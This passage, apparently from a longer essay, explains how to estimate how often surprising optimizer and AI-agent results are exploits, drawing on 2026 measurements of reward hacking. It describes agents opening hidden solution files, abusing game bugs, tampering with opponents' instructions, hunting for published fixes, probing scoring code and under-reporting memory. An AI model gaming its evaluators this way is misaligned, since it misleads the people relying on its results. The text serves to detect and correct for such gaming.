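*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured *g* on difficult problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Most were well studied, and a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The research organization Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget per attempt. The models had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a program designed to withstand cheating checked that any proof was valid and that its statement matched the original exactly. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5,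 Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

For Astra, *g* was therefore about 2.9%. Because discoveries were so rare, π reaches the running example's threshold of 0.2 once *e* is a quarter of *g*, which is about 0.7%, or one attempt in 136. An evaluator that wrongly passed attempts at that rate would justify rejecting every success that arrived without further evidence. Astra's two successes are credible because the checker was strict. With a looser judge, even a 1% error rate would have given the team a base rate of about 0.25.

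Success rates also vary widely between problems, which the average doesn't show. The researchers later made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and resolved 5 of the 68 conjectures. Astra resolved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, but two others in only one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures. The reference class should therefore account for difficulty too. If many attempts at a problem have failed, a claimed solution comes from a class with a very low *g* and needs a correspondingly reliable evaluator.

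Counting discoveries takes judgement even when the problems are stated formally. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, which included variants and separate parts of problems. By their count, the nine resolved statements came from seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved.

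Such counts are harder to find for open-ended optimization, where the aim is a better score rather than a proof. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In this system, a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. The researchers set out to report every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, improved on it in several, and fell short on others. These results give a rough idea of how often AlphaEvolve makes a discovery on similar problems.

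The paper by Georgiev and colleagues does not give π, because nobody counted the exploits. It describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve used loopholes in the problem setup. One cause was evaluators that tested a condition only at selected points. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only points on a grid, the search can return a function that dips below zero between them. Logging each such case with its score would have taken little effort and would have supplied the exploit count needed to calculate π.

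### Exploit rates of current agents

Several studies published in 2026 measured how often language-model agents exploit their tasks. Most estimate something like *e*, the rate per attempt, so a team should not use those estimates as π in the formulas.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of exploit in text games so that a program could detect their use with certainty. An agent could open a hidden file containing the solution, use a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions, or tamper with those instructions. The researchers tested 12 models and measured the share of three-game sequences in which the model used an exploit at least once. The table gives some results.

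| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the code | Read instructions | Tamper with instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Mean of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

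The model means differ by a factor of about three, but individual cells range from 0% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely opened the hidden solution but used the bug in over a third of sequences, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely used the bug but often read or altered its opponent's instructions. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behavior in one setting does not predict its behavior in another. A team that uses the mean of 17.2% as the estimate for its own evaluator could easily be too high or too low by a factor of four.

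Rates are lower on other tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A 0% rate on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model won't exploit a different evaluator, because the same model can behave unevenly across four kinds of exploit even within one set of games.

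Exploits were more common on harder tasks in more than one of these studies. Roth and colleagues made three of their games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in a word game, and most models used exploits more often as the difficulty increased. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding agents 20 programming tasks from large open-source projects and removed every copy of the published fix from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui had picked tasks hard enough to provoke this, so the finding does not give a rate for ordinary work.

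π is higher on harder tasks because genuine successes are rarer and exploits are more common. Suppose that 5% of attempts at easy tasks end in an exploit and 45% in a genuine success, so π is 0.1. If the figures for hard tasks are 15% and 5%, *e* triples but π rises to 0.75. Surprising results come disproportionately from hard tasks, so an average over all tasks will usually underestimate π for surprising results.

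Attempts to exploit a task also don't always succeed. Gui's agents searched for an answer that was not there. Roth and colleagues counted a sequence even if the agent lost the game after using an exploit. The number of such attempts that become high-scoring exploits depends on how many exploitable flaws the evaluator has, and only the team that runs the evaluator can measure that.

### What 20 audits can show

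The best source for π is therefore usually the team's own record. Suppose a team picks 20 of its past surprising results at random, investigates each one until it knows the truth, and finds 6 exploits. The estimate is 0.3, but a sample of 20 leaves a lot of room for chance. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

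where *s* is the observed share, *n* is the number of results and *z* is 1.96. With *s* = 0.3 and *n* = 20, it runs from 0.15 to 0.52.

The running example's threshold of 0.2 lies inside that interval, so the team can't tell from the audit alone whether to accept or reject surprising results. With no other evidence, the team should accept them if the true rate is 0.15 and reject them if the rate is 0.52.

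The team can still act. The expected loss from each action is linear in π, so only the average of the plausible values matters for the next decision. If the team treated every value of π as equally likely before the audit, that average is (6 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.32, and it should reject. There is roughly an 11% chance that the true rate is below 0.2 and this policy is a mistake, but the mistake would be fairly small. At a rate of 0.15, the expected loss per result is 42.5 for rejecting and 30 for accepting. At 0.52, it is 24 for rejecting and 104 for accepting.

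Uncertainty about the exploit rate matters less when a team has evidence about individual results. With the suspicion score from the worked example, a team that uses the best cut-off for π = 0.3 has an expected loss per result of 18.8 units if the true rate is 0.15 and 22.2 if it is 0.52. Both are within 4 units of the expected loss if the team knew the true rate.

Narrowing the interval takes many more audits. If the share of exploits stayed at 30%, the team would need to audit about 60 results before the lower end of the interval reached 20%. That may be worthwhile for a team that will judge hundreds of results from the same search, but hardly for one with a single result to judge.

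A team with a small sample can improve its estimate with less work by including results from a wider reference class. Suppose another model produced exploits at a rate of 10% on the same evaluator, and the team decides to give that result the weight of 10 of its own audits. It adds 1 exploit and 9 discoveries to its count, which gives 7 exploits in 30 audits, or 0.23. The estimate depends heavily on the weight, and a weight of 20 audits would lower it to the threshold. The weight should probably be small, given how much models differ on the same exploit in Roth and colleagues' table.

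The exploit rate may be above zero even when audits find no exploits. If *n* audits find none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For the 44 resolved conjectures in which the reviewer found no mistranslation, that bound is about 7%, and *OEIS Open* assumes that some of the wider set are mistranslated.

These calculations assume that the audited results are random and independent. If the team audits only the results that bothered someone, 6 in 20 will overstate the rate. Results from the same run can also share one exploit, as they did in Feldt's braking experiment. Agents with a memory can also repeat exploits, and in Roth and colleagues' longer sequences of games, a model that had used an exploit once almost always did so again. Six exploits from one run are closer to one observation than to six, so the team should draw its sample from different runs.

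### When the optimizer improves

A base rate also goes out of date, and when optimizers change every few months, this can happen before the team finishes its audits. Suppose 100 attempts with last year's model produced 3 surprising exploits and 7 discoveries, so π was 0.3. If a new model makes three times as many discoveries and the same number of exploits, π falls to 3/24, or 0.125, and the team should start accepting surprising results. If exploits triple and discoveries stay the same, π rises to 0.56. If both triple, π stays at 0.3. Hearing that a model is "more capable" or "hacks more" is therefore not enough to update π, because each description covers only one of the two rates.

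The discovery rate can jump from one model to the next. On problems 74 and 126, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts, each for less than $300, while the four other models in Adamczewski and Bloom's test failed in all eight of theirs. A team that had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol to dismiss any claimed solution to these problems would have rejected valid ones.

Exploit rates have not fallen consistently with newer models. In Roth and colleagues' games, OpenAI's o3 opened the hidden solution in 29.1% of sequences, the later GPT-5-Codex in 23.6% and the still later GPT-5.4 in none. For the bug in the code, the rates were 35%, 40% and 28%. Only five games had that kind of exploit, so these differences may not reflect a real change. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, but the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with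 every tenfold increase in program size. People tend to give stronger models bigger jobs, so exploit rates may not fall in practice as models improve.

The tasks also change, because optimizers solve the easiest open problems first and leave harder ones for the next model. Feng and colleagues thought that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were hard, and each sweep of the database leaves fewer problems of that kind. Expectations rise too, so a score that was surprising last year may be routine now. The results that still surprise people are then more extreme than those audited before, which makes old audits a poor guide to them.

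A team can account for changes to its optimizer or evaluator by recording both versions and the date for each audited result, and by giving old cases less weight after a major change. Suppose it found 6 exploits in 20 audits, then switched models and counted those audits at half weight, the equivalent of 3 exploits in 10. The estimated exploit rate is still 0.3, but the interval widens to 0.11–0.60, and the first few audits of the new model's results will move the estimate quickly.

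## Correcting for records that keep only the memorable cases

People choose stories because they are interesting, so published cases are a poor sample of all surprising optimizer results. A team with no audits of its own may therefore get the wrong base rate if it relies on the many stories researchers have collected over the years.

### How the best-known collections came about

The collection by Lehman and colleagues began when its organizers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution, the study of evolving programs and simulated organisms. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone who contributed a selected anecdote became a co-author of the article.

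An event could appear in the collection only if someone noticed it, remembered it, still read the mailing lists and thought it worth sending in. The organizers then kept 36% of the submissions. The share of events that made it through the earlier steps is unknown. The organizers say that other stories have probably been lost as researchers retired.

They also explain why most such events never reached print. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective to belong in a paper. The surprising events were often irrelevant to the question under study or got in the way of answering it. And by convention, articles describe the final successful experiments as if nobody had run any others, so they leave out faults that the researchers found and fixed along the way.

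The organizers wanted to warn practitioners about badly specified fitness functions, which calls for examples of exploits, and to persuade biologists that digital evolution is creative, which calls for examples of discoveries. The article's mix of the two reflects these aims, so the share of exploits among its 32 anecdotes is not an estimate of π.

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. The variety shows that surprises occur in more than one laboratory and more than one kind of system. The number is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many experiments the contributors ran. Ninety stories would be a lot from a thousand experiments and very few from a million. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be a better guide to frequency, though it would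 rely on self-reports.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, keeps a narrower list that covers only specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which is close to the definition of an exploit. The list had 30 examples when Krakovna posted it in April 2018, and people soon submitted 20 more through an online form. She checks each example against the definition and leaves out results that are merely surprising, so the list contains only exploits by design. She also drew on earlier lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues, so adding the two together would count some cases twice.

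### Records that keep the successes

Prize lists and laboratory announcements have the opposite bias, favoring apparent discoveries over known exploits. Judges in the contest that Gagné's group entered reward results they consider competitive with human work, so any exploit among the winners is one they missed.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If there were 90, each solution cost about $20,000 when the failed attempts are included.

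Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements of this kind "a numerator without a denominator". The mathematician Terence Tao says this happens because people who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little incentive to report it, and the reports they do make are less likely to spread. To counter this, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. It shows success rates of only one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Full counts can also be encouraging. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of its 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

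OpenAI did supply a denominator in October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Dividing manuscripts by problems gives 18%, but the manuscripts belong to only 372 groups of related results, and counting groups instead gives 9%. Neither figure is a reliable success rate, because OpenAI acknowledges that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. The figures also help little in estimating π, which requires knowing how many apparently successful proofs turned out to be wrong or to answer a different question.

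### How uneven reporting distorts the base rate

Suppose an optimizer's users see 1,000 surprising results, of which 300 are exploits, so π is 0.3. If 10% of the exploits and 1% of the discoveries become stories, the record will hold 30 exploits and 7 discoveries, and exploits will appear to make up 81% of cases. If the reporting rates are reversed, the record will hold 3 exploits and 70 discoveries, and exploits will appear to make up 4%.

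The distortion has a simple form in odds:

odds of exploit in the record = true odds × (reporting rate for exploits / reporting rate for discoveries).

In the first case the true odds are 300/700, or 0.43, and the reporting ratio is 10, so the odds in the record are 4.3. Only the ratio of the reporting rates matters, not their size, so if people reported both kinds of result ten times as often, the record would be ten times as large but the share of exploits would still be 81%. Collecting more stories in the same way therefore makes the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

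Either error would increase the average loss for the team in the running example. At the true base rate of 0.3, the best cut-off gives an average loss of 20.2 per result. If the team trusted the record full of exploits, it would set its cut-off for π = 0.81 and reject 87% of discoveries, raising the loss to 30.8. If it trusted the record full of successes, it would set its cut-off for π = 0.04 and accept about two-thirds of exploits. The loss would then be 40.9, more than the 35 from rejecting everything.

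If the reporting ratio were known, dividing the recorded odds by it would give the true odds, but in practice the ratio is a guess. If it could be anywhere from 3 to 30, a record with 81% exploits is compatible with a π from about 0.13 to 0.59. That range includes the team's threshold of 0.2, so the team could not decide based on the record.

### The two cases that leave no record

Some cases are missing because nobody knows they happened. An exploit nobody caught is recorded as a success, and a discovery that someone dismissed as a bug is either recorded as an exploit or not recorded at all.

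Lehman and colleagues include a discovery that was nearly discarded. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was working with Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes. Its digital organisms could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours but put themselves at a disadvantage. When the researchers increased that disadvantage, most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them every time the experiment was repeated. Frénoy found that the surviving genes overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion would usually damage metabolism too. He had never heard of overlapping genes and thought the result was probably an uninteresting artefact of the software. At a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that such genes exist in nature and that biologists do not fully understand how selection acts on them.

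Carole Knibbe, one of the creators of Aevol, nearly passed over another result, in her case because she thought it trivial. In her simulations, the size of the genome, including its non-coding part, varied with the mutation rate. She mentioned this to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor, and he told her that the non-coding part was a scoop. No model had predicted it. Both findings are known because of a conversation, and similar findings were probably lost because no such conversation took place.

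A team's own log can go wrong in the same way if it records the team's decisions as fact. With the best cut-off for π = 0.3, the team in the running example would handle 1,000 surprising results as follows.

| | Exploits | Discoveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 260 | 244 | 504 |
| Accepted | 40 | 456 | 496 |

If nobody rechecks these results, the log shows 504 exploits, and π appears to be 0.50 instead of 0.3. In general, the apparent number of exploits is the true number plus the false alarms minus the misses. The two errors cancel only if they are equally common, and a team that fears misses more than false alarms will choose a cut-off that produces unequal numbers of them.

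The error can also compound. If the team resets its cut-off for a π of 0.50, it will reject 69% of the next 1,000 results, even though the true rate is still 0.3. If it then uses 0.69 as its base rate, it will reject 83% of the 1,000 after that. The optimizer appears in the log to be getting worse, although only the team's cut-off has changed.

The missing cases also distort estimates of the loss from each error. An accepted exploit goes into use, where it may fail visibly and cause losses that the team can add up. A rejected discovery is not used, so the team has no such chance to learn that it was wrong. In an earlier example, *R* was 50 because rejecting a discovery wasted 10 of work and gave up 40 of benefit. Records would show only the wasted work. A team that used 10 for *R* would lower its threshold from 0.2 to 10/210, or about 0.05, and would reject many results that it should accept.

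The exploits found after deployment are probably the more damaging ones, so the average damage they do likely overstates *D*. But a total of known losses leaves out every exploit still in use, so it understates the team's total losses from misses.

### Checking results that nobody suspected

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients whose screening test was positive. Sometimes doctors have no choice. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. A surgeon can take a sample where the scan shows a bright spot, but has no site to sample if the scan shows nothing.

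The usual remedy follows a method that Begg and Greenes published in 1983, which assumes that disease is as common among unchecked patients as among checked patients with the same test result. A team can do the same for optimizer results by checking a random sample of those that nobody flagged as suspicious, then scaling up the findings to all the unflagged results.

Suppose a detector examines 100 surprising results and flags 40. The team investigates all 40 and finds 28 exploits. It also picks 6 of the 60 unflagged results at random and finds 1 exploit. Each sampled result represents 10 unflagged ones, so the team estimates 10 exploits among the 60 and 38 among all 100.

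| | Counting only checked results | After weighting the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exploits | 29 of 46 (63%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Hit rate (exploits flagged) | 28 of 29 (97%) | 28 of 38 (74%) |
| False-alarm rate (discoveries flagged) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 12 of 62 (19%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.4 | 3.8 |

The correction shows that the detector misses many more exploits than it seemed to, but that its flags are more informative. A flag's likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate looks too high when calculated from the checked results alone. The detector seems to flag most discoveries there only because the team checked so few of the unflagged ones.

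The proportions of exploits among flagged results (70%) and unflagged results (an estimated 1 in 6, or 17%) need no correction. As de Groot and colleagues explain, such predictive values are unbiased if the decision to check depends only on the test result. The team can use them directly as values of *p* in its next decision. With a threshold of 0.2, it should reject flagged results and, by a narrow margin, accept unflagged ones.

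### How much depends on a single case

That narrow margin depends on one exploit in a sample of six. If the sample had contained no exploits, the corrected hit rate would have been 100%. With two, it would have been 58%, and the estimated share of exploits among unflagged results would have been 33%, well above the threshold. The Wilson interval for 1 in 6 runs from 3% to 56%, so the 60 unflagged results could include about 2 to 34 exploits, and the hit rate could be from about 45% to 94%.

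*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows that much larger studies have the same weakness. In its hypothetical example, 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Correcting for the missing biopsies lowers the scan's hit rate from 91% to 57%. But if the 40 biopsies had found 2 cases instead of 5, the corrected hit rate would have been 77%, and with 1 case, 87%.

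They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected estimates of the area under the ROC curve were close to the true value of 0.75 on average, but individual studies varied widely, with 95% of the estimates between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of only 100 patients that gives everyone the definitive test is about as precise. Precision depended most on the number of missed cases that the definitive test found. When the simulated studies gave the test to 60% of people but to almost none of those with low screening scores, the estimates were just as unstable.

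Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published research. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected hit rate of 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. Similarly, six clean audits would not show that an optimizer team's detector catches everything.

Continued auditing makes the estimate more precise. If the same team checked one in ten of its unflagged results until it had seen 500 surprising results, it would have audited 30 of the 300 unflagged ones. If 5 of those 30 were exploits, the estimated hit rate would still be 74%, but the range would narrow to about 58–86%.

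### Making the audits random

The correction assumes that the results the team checks are a random sample of those with the same flag. If a reviewer instead picks the six unflagged results that look oddest, multiplying by ten will probably exaggerate the total. De Groot and colleagues point out that this assumption cannot be tested with data from the study, because nobody knows the true status of the unchecked cases. The team can avoid relying on the assumption by using a random number generator to choose which results to check.

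The team can audit some results with higher probability than others, as long as it fixes the probabilities in advance and records them. It might check one in five of the most valuable unflagged results and one in twenty of the rest. Each exploit found in the first group then counts as 5 in the estimate, and each one found in the second counts as 20. This puts more effort where a missed exploit would do the most harm, but a single exploit found in the second group will change the estimate a lot.

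Teams often have more than one detector, such as a monitor that reads the optimizer's code and a person who reviews its output. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a study of prostate screening, extends the Begg and Greenes method to three tests by applying it separately to each combination of test results. Three yes-or-no detectors have eight combinations, and a team needs audits for each, so the shortage of cases becomes more severe.

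Flagged and unflagged results should also go through the same check. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who could fully straighten an injured elbow could safely skip an X-ray. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray. Those who passed were supposed to get a phone call about a week later, and an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. The researchers treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and using them to correct the estimate lowered the estimated reliability of a pass below the researchers' target of 97%. An optimizer team would make the same mistake if it read every line of a flagged program but only reran the tests on an unflagged one. It also helps if the auditor does not know which results the detector flagged.

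In the cancer examples, the unchecked cases are mostly those that looked healthy. An optimizer team may also leave its rejected results unchecked, because it has thrown them away. It should therefore keep them and audit random samples of both rejected and accepted results. In the running example, 25 audits of the 504 rejected results would find about 13 exploits, and 25 of the 496 accepted results would find about 2. Scaled up to all 1,000 results, that is about 262 and 40 exploits, or 30% of the total. The team would learn that roughly half of what it rejected was good, and its estimate of π would no longer depend on which results it chose to reject. Any discoveries among the rejected results would also give it an initial idea of how much it loses through false alarms.

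### Using anecdotes as evidence

A biased record can still prove that something is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the most impressive AI results in mathematics as an "existence proof" that AI can make significant contributions to research, and exploits can serve as existence proofs too. Feldt's controllers show that a useless design can get a perfect score when a simulator mishandles one exceptional number, and they would show this even if it had happened only once in a million experiments.

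A good anecdote also explains how the exploit worked, so a team can use it to test its own evaluator without estimating π. After reading about Feldt's simulator and GenProg's empty list, a team could feed its evaluator an overflowing number, an undefined value and an empty output, and check how each is scored.

Collections of exploits also show how varied exploits are. Krakovna has found that when people hear about one exploit, they often reply that the designer could simply close the loophole. That reply is much less convincing after fifty different loopholes, because few people could have anticipated them all. Reporting bias barely weakens this argument, which depends on how many kinds of exploit exist, not on how often each occurs.

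The collections are a poor guide to which kinds of exploit are most common, though, because people retell the ones that are funny and easy to recognize. A simulator that underestimates a force by 3% may mislead far more projects than one that records a crash as a perfect landing, but the error is less likely to be retold, and many of the affected teams will never notice it. A team that tests only for exploits it has read about will therefore be best protected against the ones that are easiest to notice without a test.

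## Weighing the signs that a result is an exploit

A base rate applies to a whole class of results. To judge a single result, a team also needs evidence about that result, such as an enormous score, a strange-looking program or a warning from an automated monitor. Each sign changes *p*, the probability that the result is an exploit, according to its likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign occurs among exploits divided by how often it occurs among discoveries.

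### From a sign to a number

Audits can supply both frequencies. The team that audited 20 surprising results found 6 exploits and 14 discoveries. If 4 of the exploits and 2 of the discoveries had reached their top score in the first tenth of the search, an early peak would occur in 67% of exploits and 14% of discoveries, a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. A slower climb would occur in 33% of exploits and 86% of discoveries, and that ratio of 0.39 makes it evidence for a discovery.

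The team could instead use 0.67 as *p*, since 4 of the 6 early peaks were exploits. That works only while the base rate stays at 0.3. If a new model lowers the base rate to 0.1, the team can still use the ratios, provided that exploits and discoveries show the sign as often as before. An early peak then gives a *p* of 0.34, and a slower climb gives 0.04.

Small counts can make a sign look conclusive. If none of the 14 discoveries had peaked early, the ratio would be infinite. Adding half a case to each cell, as is done for *d*′, would reduce it to about 19.

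### Scores that look too good to be true

The most obvious sign is the score itself. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compares ways of organizing a language model's search on five tasks. In one task, CloudCast, the model writes a program that plans cheap data transfers between cloud providers. The score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars), so cheaper plans score higher.

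The researchers read the programs and found that some written by Gemini 3.5 Flash took a shortcut. One searched the functions that were running for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner", and tried to use the scoring code to test its own plans and pick the best. Genuine programs levelled off at about 0.010, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program above 0.015.

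This rule suited their purpose, which was to compare search methods whose average best scores mostly differed by a few ten-thousandths. A single exploit at 0.015 would raise the average of 12 runs by about 0.0004, enough to hide most of those differences. Discarding a real breakthrough would have done little harm, because they did not plan to use the programs.

A cloud company looking for a cheaper plan should not copy the rule. A score of 0.010 corresponds to a cost of $99 and a score of 0.015 to about $66, so the company would throw away any program that cut costs by more than about a third. It would never find out if one of those programs was genuine, because its record would exclude everything that scored above 0.015. The rule may also miss some exploits, since "typically" allows for exploits with lower scores. Sakarvadia and colleagues don't report how often either error occurs, so nobody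 can calculate a likelihood ratio from their report.

It would be better to reject results automatically only when they fall below a calculated limit. Every destination has to receive the data over some connection, so adding up the cheapest connection into each one gives a minimum cost. A program that reports a lower cost must be exploiting a fault, but if it beats the old record and stays above the minimum, the improvement could be real.

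In another case, an enormous score correctly signalled an exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krčah bred virtual creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the height of its centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw long poles with a few large blocks on top. The creatures kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

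Modest gains can also come from exploits. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had Claude Opus 4.5 write rules for a cache, a small, fast store that has to drop an item whenever it is full. In the first of two experiments in the paper's appendix, a simple evolutionary loop produced rules that beat a basic first-in, first-out policy by 3% to 5.1%. All fifty rules under-reported the memory they used for their own records, so the simulator let them keep more items than the cache had room for. This accounted for part of the gain.

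In the second experiment, a more capable coding agent gained 36.4% to 46.8% without that loophole, although its best rule overwrote a field that it was only supposed to read. The main text gives different figures for these experiments, but the agent's best gain is still the larger one. A reviewer who went by size alone would have rejected the larger gain and kept the smaller one, which came partly from false memory reports.

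### How much a high score can prove

A simple model shows why extreme scores are such persuasive evidence, and why they should be less so. Suppose that genuine scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and exploit scores follow one with a standard deviation of 3. Both curves are centred on 0. Exploits vary more because a fault in the evaluator can produce almost any score. Dividing the height of the exploit curve by the height of the genuine one gives

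likelihood ratio at *x* = (1/3) × exp(4*x*²/9).

The ratio is below 1 for ordinary scores and passes 1 at a score of about 1.6. It is about 2 at a score of 2, 18 at 3 and 400 at 4. At 5 it is over 22,000, which would settle almost any case.

These huge ratios depend on the assumption that genuine results follow a normal curve, which falls so steeply that it practically rules out breakthroughs scoring 4 or 5. The next table shows the effect of assuming instead that 1% or 5% of genuine results are breakthroughs, with scores as widely spread as those of exploits.

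| Score | Ratio with no breakthroughs | Ratio if 1% are breakthroughs | Ratio if 5% are breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 409 | 80 | 19 |
| 5 | 22,303 | 99.6 | 20 |

At very high scores, the only plausible explanations are exploits and breakthroughs. If breakthroughs make up 1% of genuine results, an extreme score is at most 100 times as probable for an exploit as for a genuine result. If they make up 5%, the limit is 20 times. The limit is one divided by the share of breakthroughs, so the share we assume restricts how strong the evidence for an exploit can be from a surprising score alone.

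Suppose 10% of all results, whatever their scores, are exploits. A ratio of 100 then raises *p* to 0.92, and a ratio of 20 raises it to 0.69. A team with a threshold of 0.2 would reject the result either way. But if discarding a breakthrough would lose 5,000 units instead of 50, the threshold would be 5,000/5,200, or 0.96, and no score could justify rejection on its own.

The team has to estimate what share of genuine results are breakthroughs. If it has confirmed 300 genuine results and none was a breakthrough, the share could still be as high as 1% by the 3/*n* rule. Three hundred cases therefore can't support a ratio much above 100, however steep the fitted curve is.

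A team can also count surprise twice. The base rate in the running example is the share of exploits among surprising results, so it already accounts for the high score. In the earlier illustration, surprising scores were 50 times as common among exploits as among legitimate candidates, which raised the share of exploits from 2% to about half. A team that starts from that half should not multiply the odds by 50 again. The exact score can still add evidence, but it may add very little. In the model with 1% breakthroughs, going from a score of 4 to a score of 5 multiplies the ratio by only about 1.2.

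### Twyman's law

People who run online experiments, which show different versions of a website to random groups of users, apply a rule to extreme results called Twyman's law, after the market researcher Tony Twyman: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Ron Kohavi recalls often invoking the law when he worked on such experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, and says that "probably 9 out of 10 times" he and his colleagues found a problem that invalidated the result. That figure comes from memory rather than a count, and it covers only the results he chose to challenge. It is also an estimate of *p*, so a team would be wrong to treat it as a likelihood ratio of 9 and multiply its base rate by it.

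In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi gives an example from the search engine Bing, where few changes to the site affect the number of sessions per user. Drawing on thousands of experiments, he assumes that the effects follow a normal curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25%. An apparent rise of 2% would be eight standard deviations from the centre, and under this assumption the chance of a real rise that large is less than one in a quadrillion.

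Thousands of experiments can't establish a probability that small. If 3,000 of them included no real rise of 2%, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. But the law also holds at less extreme odds. If faults produce an apparent rise of 2% in one experiment in 1,000 and real improvements do so in one in 9,000, nine out of ten such rises will come from faults.

Twyman's law therefore holds when faults produce extreme results more often than real advances do, which in the model above means that exploits must outnumber breakthroughs. The law fits Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, where 187 of the 200 clear-cut answers that passed the verifier failed to solve the intended problem. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open conjectures were just as surprising, but the law doesn't fit them because the strict proof checker made exploits almost impossible.

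Kohavi doesn't use the law to dismiss surprises, and his book and online course both open with surprising experiments. In his slides, Kohavi (2022) advises asking for stronger evidence, repeating the experiment and combining the results. Repetition helps when the cause might be chance, but it would not have exposed the flaw in Feldt's simulator, which would have mishandled the same number every time.

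### Signs that discoveries rarely show

Some signs are much more informative than the score because a discovery is very unlikely to produce them. Lehman and colleagues describe an example in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. A network can't learn to recognize poison from information it doesn't use, so these networks had to be scoring well some other way. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, and the networks had evolved to alternate between eating and not eating.

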